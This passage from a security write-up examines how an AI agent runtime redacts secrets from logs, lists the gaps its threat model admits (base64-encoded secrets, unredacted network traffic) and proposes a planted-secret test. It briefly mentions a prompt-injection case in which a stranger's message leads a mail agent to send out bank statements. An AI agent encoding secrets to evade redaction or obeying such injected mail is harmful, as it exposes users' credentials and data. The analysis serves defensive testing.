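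Pangolin Scale runs each agent task in a temporary container and relies on exact matching. For each task, the program that starts the agent registers every secret it hands over, along with the ordinary settings supplied with the task. It deletes those strings from its structured output before writing it. This works for passwords of any format, because the program has the actual values. Pangolin Scale's *Threat model* is unusually open about the limits:

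- A secret that the agent encodes before printing, for example in base64, doesn't match.
- The program doesn't register variables that an operator lets through from the host computer, so a key among them would appear in the log.
- The audit records contain the names of secrets, which can reveal an account and a region, but not their values.
- The redaction doesn't apply to what the agent sends over the network, and Pangolin doesn't restrict where it can connect.

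The first limit undermines one of the threat model's own examples, a tool that logs a "Basic" login header. This header encodes the user name and password in base64, so exact matching would miss them unless the operator had registered the encoded header.

Pangolin also scans settings for credentials that a developer has put in the wrong place. The scan recognises the formats of services such as AWS, GitHub and Slack, but misses database passwords and unknown formats. A sensible test would be to plant a dummy secret and have the agent print it once in plain text and once in base64. Redaction should remove the plain copy. If the encoded copy remains, the maintainers have confirmed a limit they already disclose.

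### What the mail agent's maintainers can claim

If a test with planted secrets finds no leaks, the maintainers could publish this: "We planted 50 dummy keys, passwords and phone numbers in version 2.0 of the mail agent. None appeared in the support bundle in plain text or base64. We did not test names, addresses or screenshots." An owner then knows which material and formats the result covers. The maintainers should repeat the test when the log format, the scanner or its patterns change.

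The result doesn't show who can read the unredacted data. In OpenClaw, read-only users could fetch raw settings through the status request, and a search of the support bundle would not have shown this. The test doesn't cover prompt injection either. If a stranger's message gets the mail agent to e-mail last month's bank statements, the log of that theft may be perfectly redacted. The test also wouldn't have found the file-name flaw, because that flaw runs a command without writing a secret anywhere.

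A redaction check is not an audit, even if an outside firm runs it. If Example Security had run only this test, the maintainers could say that the firm tested the redaction of support bundles in version 2.0.
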